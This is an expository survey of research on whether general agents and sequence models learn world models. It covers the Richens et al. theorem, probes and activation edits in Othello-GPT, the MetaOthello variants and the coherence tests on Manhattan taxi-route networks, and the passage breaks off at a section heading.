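Richens and colleagues prove that any agent that does well enough at a varied set of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. They use "world model" in the simulator sense, for an estimate of $P_{ss'}(a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. They argue that general agents therefore cannot work as the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested in 1991, when he argued that intelligent behaviour does not require explicit representations because the world is its own best model.

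The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the full current state and does not choose its actions at random. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then immediately turning on the dishwasher. A goal can also be several such sequences joined by "or". A goal's depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

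The proof assumes that, for every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent succeeds at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. If $\delta = 0.1$ and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 45% of the time.

To extract a transition probability, a researcher gives the agent a choice between two goals and observes its first action. Suppose the researcher wants to know how often a push opens a certain door, which swings shut again afterwards. A robot can satisfy the instructions in either of two ways:

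- turn left, then push the door ten times and have it open at most $k$ times
- turn right, then push the door ten times and have it open more than $k$ times

If the door opens on 30% of pushes, the chance of more than two openings is 62%, so an optimal robot turns right when $k = 2$. The chance of at most three openings is 65%, so it turns left when $k = 3$. The researcher can raise $k$, note where the robot switches, and estimate the probability as about 3/10. For an optimal robot, a switch at $k = 3$ means the true probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36. More pushes narrow this range, and repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the complete table of transition probabilities.

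For agents that are not optimal, Richens and colleagues prove a limit on the error. Write $p$ for the true value of $P_{ss'}(a)$ and $\hat{p}$ for the estimate. Then

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{(1-\delta)(n-1)} \cdot p(1-p)}.$$

A goal with 100 pushes has depth 201. If $\delta = 0.1$ and the true probability is 0.3, the error is at most $\sqrt{0.42/180} \approx 0.048$. For an outcome with probability 0.01, the bound is also about 0.01, so the procedure could miss the outcome entirely. An agent can therefore do well without learning much about rare events. The same bounds hold for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, if the goals are about nine times as deep.

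The result does not extend to agents whose goals all concern the very next state. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. If an optimal robot pushes a door instead of pulling it, pushing must work at least as often, but both actions might work 1% of the time or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that an outsider cannot bound any transition probability from these agents' behaviour, even when the agents are optimal.

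This result doesn't show that a next-token predictor needs no world model, even though the predictor also looks only one step ahead. The agents in the proof see the full state and only have to pick an action, whereas a next-token predictor has to assign probabilities and often has to infer the state from the history. The argument about belief states applies when it has to infer the state.

The theorem covers new goals in a familiar environment. In 2024 Richens and Everitt similarly proved that agents able to adapt to a wide range of changes in their environment must have learned a causal model of it. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals, because transition probabilities alone usually cannot determine which of two simultaneous variables affects the other.

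#### What the choices reveal about the inside

Richens and colleagues' conclusion is about what an outsider can work out from the agent's policy, the rule that determines its next action from its situation and goal. They state that the theorem does not show that the agent uses the world model, for example to plan. Because the theorem depends only on the policy, it would also apply to an enormous table that listed an action for every goal and history. An outsider could extract accurate transition probabilities from that table, but the table would not satisfy the representational definition.

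They also argue that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because those activations determine its policy. That seems right for the agent's activations across all the goals in the procedure, taken together. But the researcher has to combine the agent's answers to many goals, so the activations on any one occasion may not contain the transition table.

Richens and colleagues think relying on behaviour has an advantage over using probes, which can leave it unclear whether the world model is in the agent or in the probe. They also think interventions risk circular reasoning, because an agent that responds appropriately to edits must already have a causal model. This worry seems exaggerated, since an intervention can fail and its success is therefore a finding rather than an assumption.

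A more serious limitation is that the goals in the proof are very close to direct questions about the probabilities. A robot that correctly chooses between "at most three openings" and "more than three" has in effect answered a question about how often the door opens. It isn't surprising that answering many such questions requires the knowledge they test. The theorem would be more impressive if it used goals that people ordinarily give an agent. Richens and colleagues expect other sets of tasks to work too, but leave identifying them to future research.

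They tested the procedure in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked when their average performance was good. However, every agent was designed to plan with an explicit model of its environment, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a built-in world model but does not test whether agents without one develop their own.

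#### Random choices, simpler goals and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem in three ways, one of which allows the agent to act at random, provided that $\delta$ is less than 1/2. Without that limit, an agent could satisfy the assumption by tossing a coin between the two alternatives, and its choices would reveal nothing. Randomness also makes the estimates less precise, raising the bound in the example with 100 pushes from 0.048 to 0.074.

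Another extension uses much simpler goals, with only two sequences of subgoals to choose between. Suppose the robot can succeed either by having the door open on one push or by having it stay shut for several pushes in a row. If the door opens 30% of the time, an optimal robot would rather bet on the door staying shut for three pushes (34%) than on it opening once, but would rather bet on it opening once than on it staying shut for four (24%). These two choices show that the probability of opening is between 0.28 and 0.32. This partly answers the complaint about artificial goals, although the simpler goals still require the agent to compare probabilities.

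The proof doesn't apply to every generative model, whichever set of goals it uses. Othello-GPT isn't the kind of agent the theorem covers, because it has no goal to pursue. A language model that carries out instructions is a better candidate. But to apply the theorem to such a model, we would need to know that it performs well, relative to the best possible agent, on the particular goals in the proof, in a finite world whose rules stay the same. Fluent answers about how to achieve a goal don't show this.

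Cifuentes's remaining extension covers agents that cannot see the full state, which sounds closer to a language model's situation. Counterintuitively, the theorem then holds even if all the states look the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without ever knowing it has. After its first action it can move at random, because there is no time limit and it will eventually reach every state, so all its knowledge shows up in its first choice. A penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

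Cifuentes also concedes that if the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. This matters for generative models because next-token training scores them on sequences of tokens, not on the situations the tokens describe. A perfect text predictor would have to capture every difference in the world that affects the text it predicts, but could ignore the rest.

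## Othello-GPT: a board found inside a move predictor

None of these proofs covers Othello-GPT, so researchers had to examine its activations to find out whether it has a world model. They found a representation of the board, and the later debate is mostly about how the network computes this representation and how much of its output depends on it.

### Why legal moves depend on the board

An Othello game starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares, and Black moves first. A legal move traps an unbroken line of opposing discs, in any of eight directions, between the new disc and another of the player's discs. Each playable square has between 15 and 18 such patterns, any of which makes a move there legal. Some patterns span the whole board, so a corner move may depend on a disc seven squares away.

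A list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied, because discs never leave the board, but the discs' colours have to be worked out. A disc can change colour many times, and whether a move flips it depends on the colours of other discs at that moment, which depend on earlier moves. A player who keeps a board up to date can ignore this history. A player without a board could use heuristics such as "choose an empty square next to an occupied one", which every legal move satisfies but so do many illegal ones.

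### Training on transcripts

Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer. Li and colleagues gave it a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each playable square. The tokens did not indicate which squares were neighbours.

They trained one version on about 110,000 games from human championships and another on the 20 million random games. The championship version's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the random-game version. Nearly all later work uses the random-game version, which is also easier to interpret. Every legal move in a random game is equally likely, so there is no strategy to learn, and an ideal prediction divides the probability equally among the legal moves.

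To check whether the network had memorised its training games, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves, and retrained the network on the rest. Its top prediction was legal 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% before. This rules out memorised sequences as the explanation, but the network could still be using heuristics, because games that open with C5 soon contain the same sorts of local pattern as other games.

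### Probing for black and white

Li and colleagues then trained probes on the network's activations to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with error rates between 20% and 23% depending on the layer. The same probes on an untrained network had error rates of 27% to 29%, and always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

Nonlinear probes, small neural networks with one hidden layer, did far better than linear ones. After the seventh layer they misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but that the representation is nonlinear "in an essential way".

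A textbook chapter in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the familiar worry that the probe, not the network, computed the board. The probe's high error rate on the untrained network partly answers this worry, but training might have arranged the moves in a way that made the board easier for the probe to compute without producing a board that the network uses. To find out whether the network uses a board, Li and colleagues had to change its activations.

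### Flipping a disc inside the network

Suppose the network has read a partial game in which E6 is white, and a researcher wants its later layers to compute as if E6 were black. The list of moves stays the same throughout. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network as far as the fourth layer and apply the probe to the activations for the latest move. The probe reports the true board, $B$.
2. Write down the desired board, $B'$, which differs from $B$ only at E6. Calculate how the probe's error relative to $B'$ would change with each of the 512 activations, and adjust them all slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Repeat until the probe reports $B'$.
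3. Let the next layer run. It partly undoes the edit, because it can still draw on unedited activations from earlier moves. Edit its output in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
4. Compare the network's predictions with the legal moves on $B'$.

The adjustment in the second step is

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $p$ is the probe, $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap between the probe's report and $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each adjustment.

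Li and colleagues took the network's $N$ most probable moves, where $N$ is the number of legal moves in $B'$, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Each wrong choice therefore counts as two errors. Across 1,000 test cases, the unedited predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against $B'$. After the edit, they averaged 0.12, or about six wrong moves per hundred cases.

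They also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the most impressive of the original results, because the network cannot have learned in training which moves go with these boards. Its later layers must apply something more general than associations between familiar games and familiar replies. The test is still limited because each edit changes only one disc. A set of rules about individual lines of discs would pass it, as long as the rules used the edited board.

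*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical paper, concludes from the probes and interventions that Othello-GPT has an "accurate-but-imperfect" model of the board. That description seems to fit these results.

### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned the conclusion about nonlinearity. They probed the same network but classified discs as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" rather than black or white. A linear probe was up to 99.6% accurate with these labels, compared with at most 75% for black and white.

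A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let $s = 1$ if a disc belongs to the player about to move and $s = -1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t = 1$ if Black is about to move and $t = -1$ if White is. The disc's colour is then

$$c = s \times t,$$

with 1 for black and $-1$ for white. A linear probe can add activations together but cannot multiply them. So even if the network represents both $s$ and $t$ perfectly, no weighted sum of the two gives the colour. The nonlinear probe could do the multiplication. It was doing some work of its own after all, but only the small task of translating "mine" and "yours" into black and white.

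In the rules of Othello, colour determines only who starts, so "mine" and "yours" are the natural categories for predicting legal moves. Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers may project their own categories onto a network. If nobody had tried a nonlinear probe, researchers might have taken the linear probe's poor results as evidence that the network did not represent the board.

The new coding also made interventions much simpler. The linear probe assigns a direction in activation space to each state of each square. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of that square's "mine" direction at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the edit, which matches the result Li and colleagues got with repeated adjustments. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors.

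#### How much the move list already reveals

A probe's score means little unless we know what a simple function could work out from the moves themselves. An untrained network is an imperfect guide to this. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with a floor, the best score available from some simpler set of inputs, and a ceiling, the best score available from everything the network receives. The useful figure is the share of the gap between them that the probe covers:

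$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

For Othello, Garg set the floor at the accuracy possible from the move list without working out flips. This is about 80%, close to the accuracy of the original linear probes, so those probes may have found nothing beyond the list of moves. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" covered 92% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy, so most of what it reads depends on working out the flips. Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white covered only 45% of the gap. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe, with 98.3% accuracy, would have covered about nine-tenths, so the lower figure may reflect how Garg trained or scored the probe.

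Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set conditions for a world model to count as learned, emergent and causal. Information about which squares are empty does not count as learned, because a linear function of the moves can compute it, but information about disc colours does. The colour information also seems to be emergent, since a list of legal moves leaves the colours of many discs open, and the interventions show that it is causal. Othello-GPT therefore has a world model in the representational sense, at least for most positions.

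#### Where the board comes from, and when it comes too late

Researchers can use linear probes to trace which parts of the network contribute to its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that the network identifies empty squares early, and that a probe can tell them from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads have run. Attention heads are the components that copy information from one position in a sequence to another, and here they pass along which squares have been played so far. Some heads take information only from every other move, which separates one player's moves from the other's.

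The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. When Nanda and colleagues removed this signal for one disc, the predictions shifted towards those for the board on which that disc had not flipped. The average error fell from 1.69 to 0.49, a clear effect but less complete than that of editing the disc's owner.

A person would use the flips to update the previous board, one move at a time. Othello-GPT cannot do this for a whole game because it has only eight layers. Each update would depend on the one before, so a 60-move game would need about 60 layers, as Nanda and colleagues point out. The network must instead calculate much of the board in parallel from the whole list of moves.

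They also found that the board does not explain all of the network's predictions. If the network always computed the board and then the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about move 30, the order is sometimes reversed, more often as the game goes on. The result holds even if the probe needs to identify only the discs that make the moves legal. Late in a game there are few empty squares and most of them are legal moves, so a simple rule about a square's surroundings may be enough to predict them.

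The board still matters in these late positions. When Nanda and colleagues edited it after move 30, the average error fell from 1.99 to 0.11. They suggest that the network may contain several mechanisms for predicting moves, or that it makes a rough guess early and corrects it with the board in later layers. Either way, the network contains both heuristics and a board, and a perfect score on the next-token test could come from both.

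### A board made from local rules

The earlier experiments did not show how the network gets from moves to a board, or from a board to legal moves. In 2024 a team of interpretability researchers proposed, as their best guess, that Othello-GPT has no compact procedure for either step and relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large number of independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. They could not rule out that the network also contains a compact procedure. Many readers thought the proposal weakened the original claim.

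Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe one of the rules that the team found. It belongs to neuron 421 in one of the network's early layers. If a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". (The player who has just moved is the opponent of the player about to move.)

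The rule is sensible because a move at the edge of the board often captures discs in a line towards the centre. But it ignores the discs' colours, so it is sometimes wrong. Suppose the player who moves at A4 already owns B4, and the opponent owns C4. Nothing on that line flips, because the disc next to A4 belongs to the player who moved. The neuron still pushes the network towards treating C4 as captured. Other parts of the network have to correct the mistake, and the right answer emerges in a later layer than usual.

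The rule also applies to only one place on the board, so the same situation one column over requires a separate rule. A programmer would write a single instruction for every line. The team found other signs that the network was adding up many imperfect rules. The probe's reading for a square often rose and fell several times across layers before settling. Some neurons responded mainly to how many moves the players had made, which could help the network guess, for example, that corners are rarely available early in the game.

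The team found hundreds of neurons in the later layers that each detect patterns making one particular move legal. Neurons that did this almost perfectly covered about three-quarters of all such patterns. Switching one off lowered the probability of its move, but only slightly on average.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such neurons. They tried to predict each neuron's activity from the true board with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether a certain square is empty. With at most four questions in a row, they could predict 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one late layer fairly well ($R^2$ above 0.7). The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced such neurons with the decision trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

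They also tested whether the neurons detect the patterns that the trees describe. For 48 squares away from the centre, they switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move there legal. In positions with that pattern, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value 7.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% in positions where a different pattern made the move legal. This difference is good evidence that the neurons do detect those patterns. But in more than 90% of positions with the targeted pattern, the probability did not fall that far, so the network must have other ways of reaching the same prediction. Singh and colleagues mention one mechanism outside their analysis, circuits that Maar identified in 2025, which carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not work by discrete rules.

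#### What the local rules take away

The rules found in the 2024 analysis are parts of a process that produces and uses a board, so the results of the probes and interventions still stand. The rule about A4 changes the network's representation of the board, and the neurons in the later layers respond to patterns on the board. Singh and colleagues could write their decision trees as statements about which squares are "mine", "theirs" or empty. The analysis did not find what the sceptic had originally suggested, that heuristics might lead directly from a list of moves to a legal move without a board.

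The rules that compute the board are more worrying than the neurons that detect legal patterns, because some of those rules produce wrong results that other rules must correct. The pattern neurons are local, but so is Othello's own test for a legal move, which requires that the square be empty and that at least one of its 15 to 18 patterns be present. A network with a detector for every pattern would apply this test exactly, and a programmer who wanted to check all the squares at once might design something similar.

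The analysis does undermine the idea that training led the network to the short set of rules in an Othello manual. The evidence does not suggest that the network has a general notion of trapping a line of discs, which it could apply to a larger board or a new part of this one. The analysis also gives a reason to expect occasional failures, because the corrections depend on other rules being active at the same time, and in a rare position those rules may not be. The 2024 team suggested that this might explain the network's remaining illegal moves, but did not test the idea. Whether a collection of such rules counts as a "world model" depends partly on how unified a world model has to be.

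The interventions show only that the network uses the board for the task it was trained on. Vafa and colleagues found in 2025 that Othello networks make little use of the board when given a different task.

### Other networks

A result from one network might not hold for others. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello games, from the small GPT-2 to versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven proposed illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2 million games, the rates were between 7.6% and 16.6%. Training on ordinary text first gave no consistent advantage and often made the results worse.

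Yuan and Søgaard also asked the models for two moves in a row, and the error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. They connect this difficulty with strategic planning, but choosing a legal second move requires only knowing the board that results from the first. A system that kept an accurate board should find the second move about as easy as the first, so this result counts against the claim that the models have fully mastered the game.

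Yuan and Søgaard's main evidence for a world model comes from comparing the networks. They fed the same games to two networks, learned a linear map from one network's activations to the other's, and measured how well the mapped activations matched. The similarity scores ranged from 69% to 97%. Yuan and Søgaard regard this as stronger evidence than the earlier probes because it does not require training a probe to find particular features.

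This seems too optimistic. The method compares networks with each other and never with the board, so two networks could match closely because both represent the list of moves. The networks in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games each. Those trained on random games still proposed illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time, so whatever they had in common was not an accurate board. The study shows that different networks can learn to predict legal moves, but it is much weaker evidence that they represent the board.

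The evidence from chess is better. Chawla and colleagues cite Karvonen's 2024 study of chess-playing language models as one of several cases outside Othello where researchers have found comparable representations of the state.

### One list of moves, two boards

In ordinary Othello, each list of moves leads to exactly one board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of two games, so the same moves can lead to different boards depending on the game. The networks receive only the moves, with no label that identifies the game.

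One of their variants, NoMidFlip, has the same rules for legal moves as Othello but flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. If a move traps four discs, ordinary Othello flips all four, while NoMidFlip leaves the middle two unchanged. The boards then differ, but many of the following moves may be legal in both games. Until a player makes a move that only one game allows, an ideal predictor must consider both boards and weight each board's legal moves by the probability of its game.

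A network trained on both games came close to this ideal. It represented each square with nearly the same directions in both games, and Chawla and colleagues could use a probe trained on ordinary Othello to edit the board in NoMidFlip games almost as well as a probe trained on NoMidFlip. The representations differed most for the squares whose state was most likely to differ between the two games.

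The network also has to track which game it is in. Chawla and colleagues found that a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers does most of this tracking. They gave the network move sequences that were legal in both games, then measured the probability it assigned to next moves that were legal in only one. Normally, 48% of that probability went to moves legal only in ordinary Othello. Steering the circuit towards one game's rules or the other's, with the move history unchanged, raised this share to 68% or lowered it to 1%.

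Removing this circuit would barely change the model's score on the next-token test. When Chawla and colleagues disabled it, the total probability on valid moves fell only from 99.9% to 96.4%. But the probability on moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. The circuit matters in a minority of positions, so averaging over all positions hides most of its effect.

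Another variant, DelFlank, removes trapped discs from the board and allows a move next to any of the player's own discs. Its rules differ so much from Othello's that random games of the two can soon be told apart. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in ordinary Othello after ten moves. When Chawla and colleagues gave a network trained on both games longer move sequences that were legal in both, it represented the Othello board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. Steering its second layer towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank accuracy to 77%. The network had learned to track the DelFlank board in ordinary DelFlank games, but it did not do so for these shared sequences, where training had made that board almost irrelevant to predicting the next move.

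Chawla and colleagues kept the rules of Othello but scrambled the names of the squares in half the games. The directions representing the board in the two notations looked unrelated at first, with a similarity of about 0.03. After a single rotation of the space at each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment. Rotating the activations also let the network take a game in one notation and predict moves in the other almost perfectly. This common structure is expected if both sets of directions describe the same board, and would not obviously arise from associations between particular move names.

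## Manhattan taxi routes: correct directions, incoherent map

Othello-GPT passed the two usual tests for a world model. It predicted legal moves, and probes could recover the board from its activations. Vafa and colleagues (2024) describe networks that passed both tests but failed a third. These networks gave driving directions in Manhattan and had only directions to learn the street map from. When the researchers compared a network's predictions after different routes to the same place, they often found that the predictions did not fit a single map.

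### Streets, routes and networks

The street map is a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, with each two-way street counted twice. Each street's label is one of eight compass directions, and no intersection has two exits with the same label. The typical intersection has two exits.

Vafa and colleagues started from public records of taxi rides in early 2014, which give only the points where passengers got in and out. They matched these points to the nearest intersections and built three sets of routes:

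- *Shortest paths* contains the shortest route for each ride, 2.9 million routes in all.
- *Noisy shortest paths* imitates traffic. The researchers lengthened the streets by random amounts, found the shortest routes, and repeated this with 50 sets of random lengths, which gave 31 million routes.
- *Random walks* contains 91 million routes that start at a random intersection and take random legal turns for between 3 and 100 steps.

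Each training sequence gives the origin and destination, then a list of directions such as "east" or "north", then an end marker. It doesn't name the intersections along the way. The networks were transformers with GPT-2's design, in sizes of 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). For each training set, the results below come from the size that predicted unseen routes better, which was the smaller one for shortest paths and the larger one for the other two sets.

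No origin-destination pair appeared in both the training and test data. On new pairs, the networks produced a valid route between 96% and 99% of the time. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time.

### Telling states apart by what can follow

Each state here consists of the current intersection and the destination, and there are about 21 million states. As in cumulative Connect-4, the shortest continuation that separates two states may be long. On a regular grid, two intersections a few blocks apart can allow the same turns until one route reaches the river.

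Vafa and colleagues therefore compare the moves a network allows after two different histories. Suppose a taxi starts a round trip from the southwest corner of a square block with two-way streets on every side. "East, north" and "north, east" both bring it to the northeast corner, where it can go west or south to return. A network with a coherent map must allow both moves after both histories.

Suppose that "east, north" and "north, east" lead to the same intersection, but the network gives west a probability of 60% and south 40% after the first, and west 99.5% and south 0.5% after the second. Its top prediction is west both times, which is legal, so it passes the next-token test. But if a turn counts as allowed only when its probability is above 1%, south is allowed after the first history and not after the second. This is a compression error, a failure to treat two histories alike when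 they lead to the same state.

Distinction concerns histories that lead to different states. After "east" alone, the taxi is at the southeast corner and can go north or west. After "north" alone, it is at the northwest corner and can go east or south. North and west are legal after "east" but not after "north". Suppose the network allows north and south after "east", and only east after "north". Its output includes one of the two real differences (north), omits the other (west) and adds a false one (south). Its distinction recall, the share of real differences that its output includes, is 1/2, and its distinction precision, the share of differences in its output that are real, is also 1/2.

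The general definitions cover continuations of any length. As before, $L^W(q)$ is the set of valid continuations from state $q$, and $L^m(s)$ is the set that the network allows after history $s$. Let $B^W(q_1, q_2)$ be the continuations that are valid from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, each cut off at the first step that separates the two states. Let $B^m(s_1, s_2)$ be the corresponding set for the network after histories $s_1$ and $s_2$. Then

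$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B^W(q_1,q_2) \cap (L^m(s_1) \setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|B^W(q_1,q_2)|},$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|B^m(s_1,s_2) \cap (L^W(q_1) \setminus L^W(q_2))|}{|B^m(s_1,s_2)|}.$$

When both histories lead to the same state, the same continuations are valid after both, so recall is undefined and any difference between the continuations the network allows is an error. Compression precision is 1 for a pair of histories if the network allows exactly the same continuations after both, and 0 otherwise.

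Nobody can check every continuation, so Vafa and colleagues use samples. For the compression test, they pick a state at random and walk backwards from it twice to get two histories of equal length. They then have the network generate 30 complete continuations of the first history, and check whether it gives every turn in them a probability above 1% after the second history. If any turn falls short, the pair scores 0. More samples could only reveal more failures, so the published scores are, if anything, too high.

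### A probe that passed and a map that failed

The three networks did almost equally well on the usual tests, but their scores on the new ones were very different:

| Training routes | Next-token test | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
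| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The next-token scores are rounded, and no network was perfect. The location probe is a linear function that predicts the current intersection from the network's last layer. On an untrained network, it was right only 10% of the time.

The taxi results count against inferring a coherent map from valid output or from what a probe can decode. The probe could decode the taxi's location from the network's activations even though the network's map was incoherent. Someone who distrusted the next-token test and examined the activations instead might have wrongly concluded that the network had a coherent map.

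The two results are compatible because the probe shows only that the activations contain the taxi's location, while the compression test checks whether the network makes the same predictions for different routes that share a current location and destination. A network can represent the location even if irrelevant details of the route still affect its next turn. Vafa and colleagues did not edit the activations, so nobody knows how much the represented location influences the output. Their result doesn't count against the Othello-GPT interventions, which edited the activations to test that influence.

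Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, found a similar gap in chess. They had an opponent choose moves intended to make a probe misread the board inside a chess-playing network. Networks with ordinary next-token training on the largest datasets sometimes responded with illegal moves, and more than 80% of those moves were also illegal on the board that the probe read. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board has little causal role in most of their networks. That goes somewhat too far, because their probes, like the taxi probe, read only the last layer. A network might use a board in its middle layers to choose a move and merely retain a copy in the last layer.

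The compression scores also need careful reading, because even rare inconsistencies can lower them a lot. Suppose the 30 continuations have 40 turns each. A pair of histories then passes only if the network is consistent on all 1,200 turns. If inconsistencies were independent, a network would score 0.50 with an inconsistency in about one turn in 1,700, and 0.05 with one in about 400. Real inconsistencies probably cluster in certain places, so these rates are only illustrative, but a score of 0.50 doesn't mean that the network is inconsistent across half of Manhattan.

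The random-walk network's compression precision was 100% when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, but 50% when they compared complete continuations. It distinguished different states almost perfectly, so its one clear failure was that it sometimes treated the same state as two. The other two networks failed on both compression and distinction.

Training on shortest paths may partly explain those two networks' distinction scores, though. The test requires a network to allow every legal turn, but training only on efficient routes gives a network little basis for assigning much probability to legal turns in the wrong direction. The routes do not show whether a missing turn is impossible or merely inefficient. This explains the compression scores less well, because the most efficient way to continue from an intersection does not depend on how the taxi got there.

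### Drawing the implied map

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes imply. They kept the real intersections in place and had an algorithm add streets to fit the routes. While a route was legal, the algorithm added only real streets. When the network made an illegal turn, the algorithm added an imaginary street in that direction, choosing the endpoint that made as many of the following turns as possible legal. No intersection could have two exits with the same label or more than a fixed number of exits, and no street could be longer than half a mile or a mile, depending on the version.

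The map built from 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes looks little like Manhattan. Imaginary streets cross over real ones, and some have impossible orientations, such as one labeled "northwest" that leads east.

A single wrong turn can add an imaginary street, so a network with a perfect map would still produce some strange streets if it occasionally slipped. To test whether slips were the cause, the researchers took routes from the true map and mislabeled one turn in enough of them to match the network's share of invalid routes. The resulting map was much closer to the real one than the network's was, so the network's errors were not just slips in reporting a correct route. The mislabeled routes probably produced a better map because the turns after each error still fit the real next intersection, so a short imaginary street was enough to account for the error. After the network's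 own errors, the later turns apparently fit some more distant place.

The control matches the share of invalid routes but not necessarily the number of wrong turns in each, and a network that makes one wrong turn in a route may make several.

The choice of routes is also open to criticism. Vafa and colleagues picked origins and destinations at random, and about 20% of the random-walk network's routes between them were invalid, compared with 1% on the usual test pairs. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) that random walks give a network little practice in planning efficient routes to distant places. The network may produce an invalid route because it cannot plan that far ahead, even if its map is accurate. Vafa and colleagues partly answer this objection with further maps based on the kinds of trips each network trained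 on, which look similar to the original maps.

### Detours

If a network's map is incoherent, it should have trouble when it has to leave its intended route. Vafa and colleagues tested this by overruling the networks as they generated directions. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn. They always made sure that a route to the destination of fewer than 100 steps remained. These are the shares of routes that were still valid:

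| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

In the first row, about a third of routes failed when 1% of turns were replaced. The average shortest path has just under 40 turns, so only about a third of routes would contain even one replaced turn. A single unexpected turn therefore seems to have been enough to ruin most routes that contained one.

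In a harder version, the researchers replaced the network's choice with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. The random-walk network still completed 93% of routes when half its turns were replaced, and 51% when three-quarters were replaced.

The best-known account of this experiment exaggerates the failure. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) reports that detours made all the navigation models fail, and quotes Vafa as saying that closing 1% of streets cut accuracy to 67%. The researchers replaced turns rather than closing streets, and only the two networks trained on shortest paths had a drop that large. The random-walk network was barely affected until most of its turns were replaced, even though its compression score was only 0.50.

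### The same tests on Othello

Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to the two original versions of Othello-GPT. The two differed by only about five percentage points on the next-token test, but by far more on the coherence tests. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27.

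These results support the claim that the random-game version has a coherent board, without requiring a look inside it. But the compression test is less thorough here than for taxis. To find histories that lead to the same board, the researchers simulated 1,000 random games and looked for boards that occurred in at least two. Random games soon diverge, so most of these boards must come from the opening.

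The detour test covers whole games. When the researchers replaced half of the moves with random legal ones, the version trained on random games still completed 99% of games legally. The version trained on championship games completed 66% with 1% of moves replaced and only 5% with 10% replaced. Its illegal moves in the unfamiliar positions that follow a bad move are errors, even though a model trained on strong players' games could reasonably give low probability to bad but legal moves.

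### Why random routes gave the best network

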